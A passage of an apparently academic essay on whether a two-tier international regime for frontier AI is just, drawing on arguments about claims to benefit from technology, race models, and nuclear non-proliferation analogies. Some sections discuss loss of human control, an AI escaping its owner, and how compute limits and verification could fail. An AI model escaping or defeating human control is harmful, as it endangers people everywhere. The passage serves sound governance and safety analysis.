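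The other reason to keep an unused right is that it gives its holder equal standing. When only men could vote, a woman with no interest in politics could still object that the law treated her as less than a full citizen. Brazilians could make a similar complaint about a two-tier regime for frontier AI, even if their country had no plans to build it. Brazil has already objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminated between states, and it stayed out of the treaty for thirty years before joining in 1998.

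The comparison with voting has limits, because a vote gives a citizen some control over other people's decisions, while a right to build gives Brazil no control over what American companies do. An equal right is also the easiest kind of equality for the leading states to offer, because they could recognise Brazil's right to build without giving up any chips, money or part of their lead.

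## Whether everyone has a claim on advanced technology

An equal right to build frontier AI would be of little use to most countries, but a share of what the technology produces could be worth much more to them. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to such a share. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to meet the claim, though they write in a personal capacity.

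In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. To protect their business, the family hid the instrument for more than three generations. Other doctors adopted forceps only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar device in 1723. By contrast, when Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let every other carmaker use the patent without paying. The belt has since saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone.

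Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend what they call the *Central Claim*, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They call a technology advanced if it could transform many parts of life and do enormous good, as electricity did, and they expect AI to qualify. People benefit materially only if they receive goods or services, not just the opportunity to get them. For example, a free medical chatbot doesn't benefit a villager without internet access, which about two billion people still lack.

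In Hohfeld's terms, this is a claim to assistance. It concerns only benefits. The paper sets aside whether people also have a right to say how a technology is governed, although its authors think they probably do. The paper offers five arguments for the claim because its authors think none is enough alone.

### Human rights and essential goods

Everyone has a right to basic goods such as food, health care and education. If people need a technology to get these goods, they have a claim to the technology too. For example, if only one drug can stop an epidemic, the patients' claim to the drug overrides the owner's right to withhold it.

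Few technologies are strictly necessary in this way, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also count those that are the best feasible means. Mobile phones have helped people in poor countries find buyers, get health advice and cope with emergencies, without waiting decades for better institutions. In mid-2026 Gabriel and Kasirzadeh thought most uses of AI were not yet important enough to qualify, but they expect the content of human rights to grow with technology. If AI makes accurate diagnosis routine, the right to health may come to include it.

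States have the first duty to fulfil these rights. When they fail, the duty passes to whoever can help, which may be an AI company.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that this claim is limited. Everyone has the rights, but only people whose rights are unfulfilled can demand anything, and only until their needs are met, so a well-insured patient in Zurich, for example, has no claim under this argument.

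Statists can accept it for the same reason. It is close to what they already call a humanitarian duty. Nagel (1977), in *Poverty and Food*, put inequalities that leave some people starving "in a different moral class" from those that give some people luxuries and leave others in marginal poverty. A statist might still say that the duty belongs to governments, not companies.

### Doing great good at small cost

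The argument from beneficence has no such limit. Its most demanding version comes from act consequentialism, the theory that people must always do whatever has the best overall results. Since many people reject that theory, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a weaker principle, that we ought to do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice from us. Developers of advanced technology can often help millions of people with little sacrifice, so they ought to.

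Frontier AI is a hard case for the proviso about cost because it is extremely expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be judged relative to the gain, and that the gain could be vast. They admit that some philosophers, such as Richard Miller, think the absolute cost to the giver always matters, and that this view needs more attention.

Sharing a system can cost far less than building it. Suppose a tutoring system took $2 billion to develop and costs ten cents a month for each child who uses it. Serving another million children would cost $100,000 a month, which is small for a large company. But investors who know that the company will have to give the system away may not put up the $2 billion.

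A further problem is that a duty to do good does not always give anyone a claim. If I ought to give a tenth of my income to charity, no particular charity can demand the money from me. Doing the most good also does not guarantee something for everyone. A company that could reach either ten million people in a city or ten thousand on scattered islands would do more good in the city, and the islanders might get nothing. This argument is therefore a better reason to think that developers should share widely than that each person has a claim.

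Statists agree that foreigners' lives matter, so they have no reason to reject the ethical case for a company sharing its gains from advanced technology with people abroad. They would deny only that a company acts unjustly if it keeps the gains that remain once severe need has been met.

### Circumstances of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. The third argument, which applies luck egalitarianism to such facts, is that it is unfair for people's prospects to depend so much on where they were born, that people with good fortune have a responsibility to make things fairer, and that technology is one of the most powerful ways to do so.

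One objection is that transferring money might help people more than sharing technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology shapes which opportunities people have later, and that rich countries are not making the necessary transfers anyway. They have more trouble answering critics who agree that the world is unfair but deny that this alone obliges anyone to change it. They say defenders can insist that fairness matters, or can also look for other grounds of justice, which the remaining arguments provide.

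This argument supports giving more only to people whose prospects are worse than others'. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe it as covering everyone and having no ceiling, and it does still apply after severe poverty ends. But someone born rich in Zurich could not use it to claim more, and fairness might even require her to give something up.

This argument is also the one that most clearly depends on cosmopolitan premises. Nagel would reject its first step because he thinks that unchosen inequality is not unjust in itself.

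### The shared stock of knowledge

The fourth argument starts from how people produce technology. AI developers rely on centuries of earlier work, including Leibniz's binary arithmetic and Boole's logic. They also rely on public universities, online data, power grids and mines around the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge, and they think it creates debts in two ways.

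The first debt arises because generations of people have kept science going for the common good. They did so under a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called *communalism*, which holds that those who draw on the common stock of knowledge should add to it. The second arises because miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers help to make AI possible today, and people who contribute to a joint effort should get a fair return. Companies already pay wages, taxes and suppliers, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments are fair to everyone, for example to the people who mine rare earths.

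Neither debt stops at a threshold, because a contributor does not have to be poor to deserve a return.

### Nozick's objection

The best-known objection to such debts comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he attacks a principle of fairness that he attributes to H. L. A. Hart and Rawls. The principle holds that when people restrict their own liberty in a scheme that benefits everyone, those who have benefited owe them similar restraint.

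Nozick argues that receiving a benefit you did not ask for does not oblige you to give something in return. Suppose your neighbours find a public address system and assign each resident one day a year to run it. You have sometimes opened your window to enjoy the music. Nozick thinks you still have no obligation to take your turn, since you might prefer to keep your day and have no broadcasts at all. Similarly, someone who throws a book into your house cannot then demand payment for it. He draws the same conclusion about the language and institutions we inherit from long-forgotten people, which do not leave us with "a general floating debt" that society can collect. An AI company could use this argument to deny that it owes society anything for inherited knowledge such as calculus.

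Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that Nozick is attacking debts that others may collect by force, so fairness might still require a return that nobody may enforce. They add that his examples involve people who benefit passively, whereas AI developers gather public knowledge on an industrial scale, train systems on it and sell the results.

This second reply draws on A. John Simmons's distinction, in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979), between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. In his example, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well because the piped water has turned yellow. One resident, Jones, angrily refuses to take part. Once the well is working, he goes there every night and takes water that nobody will miss. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he owes his share because he went out of his way to get the benefit.

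A company that copies billions of web pages looks much like Jones. It cannot say that anyone forced the pages on it. The fact that the pages are still there afterwards doesn't help its case, since nobody missed the water Jones took either.

But Simmons thinks that accepting a benefit creates an obligation only if people see it as the product of a cooperative scheme and not as free for the taking. Jones knows that his neighbours pay for the well, whereas a mathematician who publishes a theorem normally intends others to use it without paying. A company's active use of the theorem therefore shows that it chose the benefit, but not that it owes anything in return.

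What a company owes for its use of science would have to be based on the norm of communalism, which most obviously requires contributing more knowledge. A company that published all its research could reasonably say that it had repaid science in kind. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that a fuller return would also pay for the health and education of people who will support science in future, including gifted children who would otherwise never get the chance to invent anything. That would be a good use of the money, but it is less clear that the norm requires it.

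Someone would also have to decide what counts as enough. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, considers a runner who uses paths that his neighbours clean each week. He does not help, but he bakes them cakes, which seems fair. A mother who never takes her turn in the school carpool, and writes her neighbours a poem instead, has a weaker case. The return should be proportionate, and people tend to overrate their own contributions. Klosko therefore thinks that members of large schemes should settle such disagreements democratically. No global procedure exists for doing this, so each AI company would decide for itself whether a free chatbot was a sufficient return. In practice, a claim to benefit may be worth little without some say over how much the companies owe.

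Cullity disputes Nozick's starting point in *Cooperation and Public Goods*, arguing that people can be wrong to refuse to pay for a public good they never requested, and that others may sometimes force them to pay. If Nozick is right about force, the debt gives a company a moral reason to share its gains, but an international agency could not use the debt to justify taxing it.

### A debt to contributors or to everyone

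Even if developers owe a debt, they may not owe it to everyone. Jones, for example, owes something to the neighbours who dug the well but nothing to the people in the next town.

The people with the clearest claims on an AI company are those who contributed something specific and got too little for it. They might include a novelist whose books it used without permission, a badly paid data labeller in Kenya, or a miner whose health was ruined by the work. The company could settle each of these claims by paying the person, but it can't repay long-dead thinkers such as Leibniz, whose work AI also builds on.

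Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that fishers, small children and the inhabitants of remote islands seem to have contributed little or nothing to the technology. One of their two answers is that humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common, so that everyone can demand a return when developers use them. In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, Steiner argues from rights to natural resources that each person is entitled to an unconditional grant of capital. This argument would include the islanders, but as part-owners of resources such as copper rather than as contributors to knowledge. Raw materials account for only a small part of AI's value.

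The other, practical answer is that almost everyone has contributed and nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best way to give contributors what they are owed is to benefit everyone.

This answer works better the more people contributed. Suppose developers owe contributors a total of 100 and pay 1 to each of the world's 100 people. If 95 people contributed equally, 95 of the 100 goes to people with a claim to it. If only 20 did, contributors receive 20 and the other 80 goes to people who were owed nothing. Some contributions, such as hours of data labelling, are also fairly easy to trace, and a small payment to everyone would be a poor substitute for the missing wages.

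Contributions are also unequal, in ways that favour the rich. English dominates online content, and rich countries pay for much of the world's science. If claims depended on contribution alone, an American professor would have a larger claim than a farmer in Chad. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve more.

If we count indirect contributions, a farmer who grew the cotton for a programmer's work shirt contributed to the technology the programmer built. But someone paid her for the cotton, so her complaint must be that the price was unfair. That complaint is about the world economy, and it would be just as strong if the programmer had worked for a bank.

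The argument from knowledge therefore shows that contributors are owed a return, sometimes a large one. It gives everyone a claim only if combined with common ownership or the argument about economic institutions. The narrower claim about contributors needs no cosmopolitan premises. A statist who thinks fellow citizens owe one another a return for sustaining the state can hardly object to compensating foreigners for their contributions to AI.

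### Global economic institutions

The last argument is that principles of justice apply to the world economy because it is cooperative, its rules are coercive, and people cannot avoid its effects on their lives. This argument does not depend on who helped to build AI. Philosophers disagree about which principles apply, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid choosing by arguing that the world does not meet even the less demanding ones. About 650 million people are hungry. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while exposing those in poor countries to competition, and rulers can sell their country's natural resources and keep the money.

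People who benefit from an unjust system, or who have the power to correct it, share a duty to help correct it. AI developers fit both descriptions. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have warned that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries made by joining the world economy, so developers could also make the injustice worse.

The main difficulty for Gabriel and Kasirzadeh is the disagreement over principles. Because they avoid it, they can show that developers and rich states owe something, but not how much or for how long. If justice requires only that everyone has enough, the claim ends once everyone has enough, but under a global difference principle it has no such end point. Since the duty is to correct an injustice, it gives no claim to people whom the system treats fairly or generously.

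The version that appeals to a global difference principle is plainly cosmopolitan. David Miller could accept a weaker version based on exploitation. Nagel could accept only the parts that concern human rights and severe need.

### What would satisfy the claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that the claim holds in most cases unless weightier considerations defeat it. It allows large rewards for inventors, who may deserve them and may need them as an incentive, but it rules out a right to keep all the benefits. They argue that inventing something does not obviously give everyone else a duty to leave it to the inventor, especially when other people helped.

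Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how the benefits should be shared. A developer could give its technology away, sell it cheaply or share the income from it. One proposal, the Windfall Trust, would put a percentage of the returns from advanced AI into a trust for all living people. Markets have already spread consumer chatbots quickly, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will be enough. Poor countries also need the infrastructure to run AI systems, and applications designed with the people who will use them.

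A two-tier regime could pass this test, but it would fail if the states permitted to build frontier AI kept the gains. If Brazilian clinics and schools had good AI systems at prices they could afford, Brazilians might have everything the Central Claim requires, even though their country was forbidden to build such systems.

### From a claim to benefit to a claim to build

In both opening examples, people benefited because other makers obtained the design. Volvo's rivals could build the seat belt, and any instrument maker who read Palfijn's description of his forceps could make them. The norm that people should share what they learn from common knowledge would let other makers obtain AI designs in the same way, and it comes closer than anything else in the paper to giving other countries the means to build AI.

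Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit that norm, however. They allow developers to withhold knowledge about a technology that could do great harm as well as great good, provided that the benefits reach people in some other way, such as through safer tools or services. Frontier AI is an obvious candidate for this exception, so a developer could keep secret the knowledge that others would need to build it.

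A claim to use AI does not include a claim to build it, just as a claim to food does not include a claim to a farm. Someone who wants the farm needs a further reason, such as that the shops may close or that it matters to live off one's own land. Similarly, someone might want to build AI because others could cut off access to it, or because self-reliance matters.

One problem is insecurity of supply, since people do not reliably have a benefit that a supplier can withdraw at any time. Ross Douthat's column *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026) warns that if economies come to run on American models, the US government will control the "on-off switch". *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes how a brief shutoff of leading American models increased Europe's desire for its own AI.

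But a country can usually secure a supply in other ways. *AI and sovereignty* (Allas 2026) cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three quarters of the trade that depends on a few suppliers. Frontier AI may belong to the remaining quarter, since only American and Chinese companies are near the frontier, but a country can also keep an older model in reserve. Suppose that a rented frontier system is worth 100 a year to Brazil, that losing it without a replacement would cost 200 through disruption, and that an older model on Brazil's own computers is worth 70.

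| Arrangement | Value if supply continues | Value if the supplier cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Rented system only | 100 | −200 |
| Older model only | 70 | 70 |
| Rented system with older model in reserve | 100 | 70 |

If the chance of a cut-off is one in ten, renting alone is worth 70 on average, no more than the older model. Renting with a reserve is worth 97, less the cost of keeping the reserve ready. Brazil does not have to build the reserve if it can get a copy of someone else's model. The risk of a cut-off supports a claim to build only if nobody will supply an adequate copy, or if the available copies fall so far behind that they are of little use. Even then, Brazil would need only a system good enough for its clinics, which might be well short of the frontier, and it could build one jointly with other countries.

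A right to build the technology would also not make people more secure in a country too poor to use that right, such as Chad. For them, the same reasoning supports a guaranteed supply of the technology.

The other reason is the value of self-rule. A father who makes every decision for his adult daughter wrongs her even if he chooses well and always will. Similarly, Brazilians might object that foreigners decide how the AI in their courts and schools works, however generous and reliable the supplier is. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention, but don't develop, the related argument that wide access to technology could stop some people from imposing their will on others.

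Self-rule does not require a country to make everything it depends on. Portugal governs itself without making its own airliners. Self-rule supports a claim to build AI only if AI will be so closely involved in public decisions that a country cannot control them without building its own systems, and if neither a vote on the rules nor the freedom to adapt a foreign model would be enough. In that case, it supports a claim that others should not stop Brazil from building, at least while its systems do not endanger them. It does not show that anyone has to pay for the data centre. Insecurity of supply, if it supports building at all, could support a claim to help with the cost, because those who owe the benefit have to provide it in a form that lasts.

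The two claims can also conflict. If Brazil replaced a foreign diagnostic system with a worse one of its own for the sake of self-rule, some patients would get the wrong diagnosis. Those patients have a claim to benefit from the better system, and their own government would be denying them that benefit.

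## Whether preventing catastrophe justifies unequal rights

Even if Brazil has a claim that others leave it alone while it builds its own AI, the claim lapses if its systems endanger people elsewhere. Supporters of a two-tier regime think that frontier AI does endanger them. They have in mind catastrophes on the scale of a nuclear war or worse, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over systems far more capable than people. Their argument has four premises:

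1. The more developers there are at the frontier, the higher the risk of catastrophe.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. A limit on the number of developers would lower the risk.
4. No arrangement that gives every state the same rights would do as well.

If these claims are true, and if we may restrict some people when nothing else will protect others from grave harm, then some states may build frontier AI and forbid others to do so.

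Belfield makes a version of this case when he proposes chip controls to keep companies from training frontier systems in states where those systems are more likely to be unsafe or insecure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) defend a narrower restriction. They would keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors, while the great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. This would not exclude Brazil unless it were classed as a rogue actor.

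### How more developers add to the risk

A new developer can raise the risk of catastrophe by adding one more place where an accident or theft could happen, and by giving the other developers one more competitor to beat. Gan (2026) models the second effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In the model, a few companies compete during the months in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use to make its systems more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all the companies, but reaching that level early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

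Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers *H* by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start helps in winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term rises with *N* because each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The second rises because there are more rivals to take the prize from. If one rule set the same pace for every company, the threshold would be just *r*, since one of them would win the prize at any pace.

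| Companies | Cut in *H* needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 0.050 | 11% | 53% |
| Three, racing | 0.083 | 50% | 75% |
| Four, racing | 0.106 | 95% | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 6% |

The risk figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. The model also describes companies rather than states, which have armies and spies as well as commercial motives.

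The direction of the results still supports the first premise, but their relative size weakens the case for excluding Brazil. Keeping a fourth company out of the race avoids a 6 percentage point rise in risk, whereas binding the three already racing to one rule lowers the risk by 69 points. A ban on Brazil would leave the American companies at the frontier racing one another. The rule would have to cover newcomers too, because restraint by one company achieves little. If just one of the three slows to the common pace, the risk falls only to 57 percent.

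*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. It found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. This is a reason to worry about latecomers, but also about whichever of the United States and China is losing, and about an excluded state that evades the ban, since its project would be behind and hidden from inspectors.

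### Harm in both directions

The second premise is the easiest to accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to build AI far beyond human ability could be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of what it built. War becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides may expect to win. Losing control could threaten the survival of people everywhere, including in countries that never joined the race.

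In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) begin with racing advocates' own assumption that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack the data centres before the system is finished. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people who directed it enormous power at home.

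None of these dangers depends on the developer being new or poor. If a Brazilian system could kill people abroad, so could an American one, which gives Brazilians a complaint against the states that already build such systems. Rawls holds that no people may use its independence to subjugate another, and it would be strange if a people could still expose others to destruction through carelessness. But this limit on independence applies equally to every people, so a careful Brazilian developer might stay within it even though a careless American one would not.

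### How long a limit would last

On the third premise, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines in *The Closing Window* how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Restraint looks feasible for now because chipmaking and computing power are so concentrated. But a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. Better algorithms are also reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

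If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at the slowest of those rates a developer could train its equivalent on about 400 chips five years from now. At the fastest, a developer could do it on fewer than 30 chips two years from now. A ban that works by keeping large numbers of chips out of Brazil would fail at some point as the number needed fell.

Much of the research that would defeat the ban is likely to come from the permitted developers. Barnett's plan therefore binds the leaders as well. It prohibits training runs above a compute threshold, restricts research that would undermine the threshold, and has states verify one another's compliance. Barnett also points out that nobody could prove to other states that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted, because the weights of even the top open models take only about a terabyte. A two-tier regime would allow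 some states to create the files that it needs to keep from everyone else.

Limits also depend on cooperation. Barnett expects that some states may stockpile chips if they foresee a ban, and that some may refuse inspection. A state that expects to be in the restricted tier of a two-tier regime has more reason to do both than one that expects the same limit as everyone else.

### Equal ways of limiting numbers

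The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. The other three show at most that there should be few frontier projects or none, which does not require giving some states rights that others lack. A universal halt would leave no projects. A joint project would leave one, and every state would give up its right to build separately. A common safety standard might leave several developers, but all of them would have to pass the same test.

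Supporters of a two-tier regime have to show that each of these alternatives would work less well. They can object to a halt on the grounds that somebody may cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, examines a pause in which the United States and China declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train only in audited clusters. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so each year a side that cheated could reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other less time to respond. The two countries would need ever closer monitoring, which might eventually become more than they were willing to accept.

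This is a serious difficulty for a long halt, but also for a two-tier regime that permits both the United States and China to build. The two would either race or agree to go slowly and have to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think that both would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other, which would make verification the main obstacle. A regime with a single permitted builder would avoid a race between permitted states, but it would give that builder's rivals the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

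Complete openness is another equal arrangement. In Gan's model, companies slow down to the common pace if they all publish their findings at once, because none can get ahead and each then takes the whole danger into account. Gan concedes that real publication is late and incomplete. The model also covers only catastrophes in which an AI escapes control, not those in which terrorists use the published findings. For a government worried about engineered pandemics, openness would be a poor substitute for limits.

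A joint project is more promising, though the nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an inequitable attempt to preserve American dominance (*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, 2025). An arrangement with equal final terms can still be unfair if some states have to give things up before others do.

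The builders might also say that they will never accept a halt or a joint project, so a two-tier regime is the best available option. The philosopher G. A. Cohen compared arguments like this to a kidnapper's. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, and that this child will come home only if the parents pay, so the parents should pay. The reasoning may be sound, but the kidnapper cannot offer it as a justification, because he makes the second premise true. Similarly, Brazil might be wise to sign a two-tier treaty if the alternative is an open race, but the United States might still act unjustly by offering nothing better.

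The leading companies have done little to find out whether an equal limit is possible. In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

### An invented example

The invented figures in this example show how a regime can lower the risk of catastrophe and still be bad for some of the people it protects. Each cell gives a group's well-being if no catastrophe occurs, followed in brackets by its expected well-being. A catastrophe leaves everyone with 0, so expected well-being is the first number multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

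| Regime | Risk of catastrophe | World's poorest | Middle-income states that a two-tier regime would exclude | Building states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open development | 10% | 40 (36) | 70 (63) | 80 (72) |
| Two-tier, nothing shared | 4% | 35 (33.6) | 55 (52.8) | 100 (96) |
| Two-tier, benefits shared | 4% | 50 (48) | 62 (59.5) | 90 (86.4) |
| Halt for all | 1% | 30 (29.7) | 50 (49.5) | 55 (54.5) |

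Exclusion without sharing cuts the risk by more than half but still leaves the poorest worse off than open development does. If exclusion always brings the risk down to 4 percent, they gain from it only when the risk under open development is above 16 percent. At 16 percent, the expected value of open development to them is 84 percent of 40, or 33.6, the same as under exclusion. If exclusion instead removes three fifths of the risk, the threshold is about 19 percent. Both thresholds lie between the AI researchers' median estimates and the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether exclusion helps the poor.

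Sharing raises the poorest to 48, well above their score under any other arrangement in the table. On average, it leaves everyone better off than open development would except the excluded middle-income states, which score 59.5 against 63 even after we count the extra safety.

The builders could compensate the excluded states for this loss. Raising the excluded states' outcome from 62 to about 65.6 would make up the loss, and the builders' outcome could fall from 90 to 75 before they did worse than under open development. The builders could therefore provide full compensation unless the excluded states had more than about four times the builders' population. If the builders refused, they could not justify the loss as necessary for safety.

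The halt is the safest regime but the worst for all three groups. It would be better than shared exclusion for the poorest only if shared exclusion carried a risk above about 41 percent, or if a catastrophe were much worse than 0. A catastrophe might be that bad, because human extinction would also deprive every later generation of life. With the risks in the table, the halt is better for the poorest if we value a catastrophe below −610, which is roughly twelve times as far below zero as shared exclusion puts them above it. Some longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, would readily accept such a value.

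### What each theory would choose

By a global difference principle, shared exclusion is the most just arrangement because the poorest do best under it. Unshared exclusion is unjust because it leaves them worse off than open development would. Pogge would add that people everywhere should have roughly equal influence over the rules, but the table doesn't show who writes them.

A strict luck egalitarian, who cares only about equality, would prefer the halt because it has the smallest expected gap between the building states and the poorest. The gap is 24.8 under the halt, 36 under open development, 38.4 under shared exclusion and 62.4 under unshared exclusion. But every group has less under the halt than under any other option. Most luck egalitarians also care how well off people are, and they could accept shared exclusion as unfair but worthwhile.

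Rawls would object to imposing shared exclusion on the middle-income peoples, because gains to others cannot outweigh their hardship. They might agree to it freely if the builders compensated them and gave them a part in running it. He would also hold the builders to the same safety standard.

Nagel and Blake would not require the building states to share their gains equally with anyone abroad. Those states' own citizens do best under unshared exclusion, at 96, but only the danger could justify their forbidding others to build. Suppose a person needs 40 to escape severe need. If no catastrophe occurred, the unshared regime would put the poorest at 35, and the building states would have a humanitarian duty to raise them to 40, but not to 50.

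By Sangiovanni's reasoning, the excluded states have a claim to a return for their restraint. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth 100 to the builders, lowering the risk from 10 to 4 percent is worth 6 to them, and the excluded states helped to lower it. This is a rough estimate of how much there is to divide, not of how to divide it fairly. Valentini would ask the builders to justify the ban to each person it restricts, and they could not do so if an arrangement with equal rights would be as safe and leave those people better off.

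Republicans would say that the most important fact about each regime is who controls it, which the table omits. Builders who share voluntarily can stop whenever they like. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI, describes a similar problem with nuclear inspections. States without nuclear weapons have little power to contest how the agency's rules are enforced, which the paper calls structural domination. A republican might therefore prefer a halt that all states controlled to a more generous regime that only the builders controlled.

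### Why the worst outcome cannot decide

The *maximin* rule compares options only by their worst possible outcomes and chooses the one whose worst outcome is best. It is a tempting way to compare regimes when the stakes include extinction, and Rawls's parties reason in a similar way in the original position.

Maximin cannot rank these four regimes. Each could end in catastrophe, which leaves everyone with 0, so all four tie. The rule ignores probability, so it does not count the halt's main advantage over open development, which is a lower chance of catastrophe.

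Breaking the tie by the next-worst outcome makes the problem worse. For the poorest, shared exclusion would rank first with 50, open development second with 40, and unshared exclusion third with 35. This order would stay the same even if the risk of open development rose to 90 percent. The difference principle avoids this result if we apply it to the expected prospects of the worst-off group, as the example does.

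*Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass 2020) discusses a better rule, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan proposed for nuclear policy. Under this rule, we should choose the policy most likely to avoid the worst disaster, unless it raises the probability of a lesser disaster by significantly more than it lowers the probability of the worst one. The halt lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points compared with shared exclusion. If having only 30 is a disaster for the poorest, the halt makes that disaster 99 percent likely, and we should reject the halt under McMahan's rule. If 30 is enough for a tolerable life, the rule favours the halt. So even someone who gives priority to avoiding catastrophe needs a view about how badly off the poor would be without AI.

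Bass adds that people struggle to judge middling odds. No sensible person would accept a 50 percent chance of nuclear war to prevent a 50 percent chance of a conventional attack, but it is much harder to say whether to accept a 20 percent chance of nuclear war to prevent a 60 percent chance of a conventional attack. The estimates are also often rough. President Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even.

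### Whether unfairness matters when survival is at stake

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, so people have argued for decades about whether the danger of these weapons excuses unequal rights. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, defends the inequality in an essay for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He writes that powers have always tried to keep new weapons to themselves, as the Byzantines did with Greek fire, an early incendiary weapon. Ford thinks nuclear weapons differ because they could destroy humanity, and that this makes complaints about unfair possession irrelevant. In his view, giving more countries the bomb would be no remedy, and an unfair arrangement that prevents a nuclear war is "a perfectly good solution".

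Ford is right that nobody should want a fairer distribution of the means to end civilisation. But Ford compares an unfair arrangement that is safe with a fair one that ends in catastrophe, and there are usually other options. In the invented example, the shared and unshared two-tier regimes carry the same 4 percent risk, so choosing between them on grounds of fairness would not increase the risk. If avoiding catastrophe did override everything else, that would favour the halt, under which the builders have to stop as well. Ford leaves open whether anyone should have nuclear weapons at all, and says that this is a separate question from fairness.

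Bass asks which governments may hold nuclear weapons. He takes seriously the complaint that the world order is hypocritical and racist, but thinks the answer is fairer policies from the powerful countries, not more bombs. He is unconvinced by the "nuclear apartheid" argument that if one country may have the bomb, others may too. He argues that a man who commits fraud does not entitle his neighbours to do the same. He adds that decent societies restrict dangerous things, such as flamethrowers and morphine, and that nobody can reasonably object if a restriction serves public safety and does not discriminate arbitrarily.

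Under Bass's own standard, a government may acquire nuclear weapons only in self-defence, against an enemy whose victory would destroy liberal civilisation, and only after it has tried every reasonable diplomatic and conventional option. It must answer to its citizens, must not use the weapons for blackmail or help others to get them, and must work to give them up once the emergency has passed. Bass applies this standard to the existing nuclear powers too and concludes that it would probably disqualify every strategic arsenal. Israel comes closest to meeting it, but would have to show that it had done all it reasonably could to make peace.

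Brazil cannot justify building a dangerous AI system by pointing out that the United States has built one, but this does not justify the American system either. A strategic nuclear weapon protects its owner by threatening to kill enormous numbers of civilians, which is why Bass accepts one only in an emergency. That requirement would be too strict for a system used mainly for medical research, but the states that already build frontier AI must also meet whatever safety standard is appropriate for it.

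Bass also doubts that democracies are much safer owners of nuclear weapons, since a president may have only minutes to decide and no time to consult the legislature. Training a frontier model takes much longer, so a legislature could debate it first. A democracy could therefore make a better case for being trusted with AI than with the bomb, if it used that time for debate. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to make governments work quickly and in secret, which would remove most of this advantage.

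### What made the nuclear inequality tolerable

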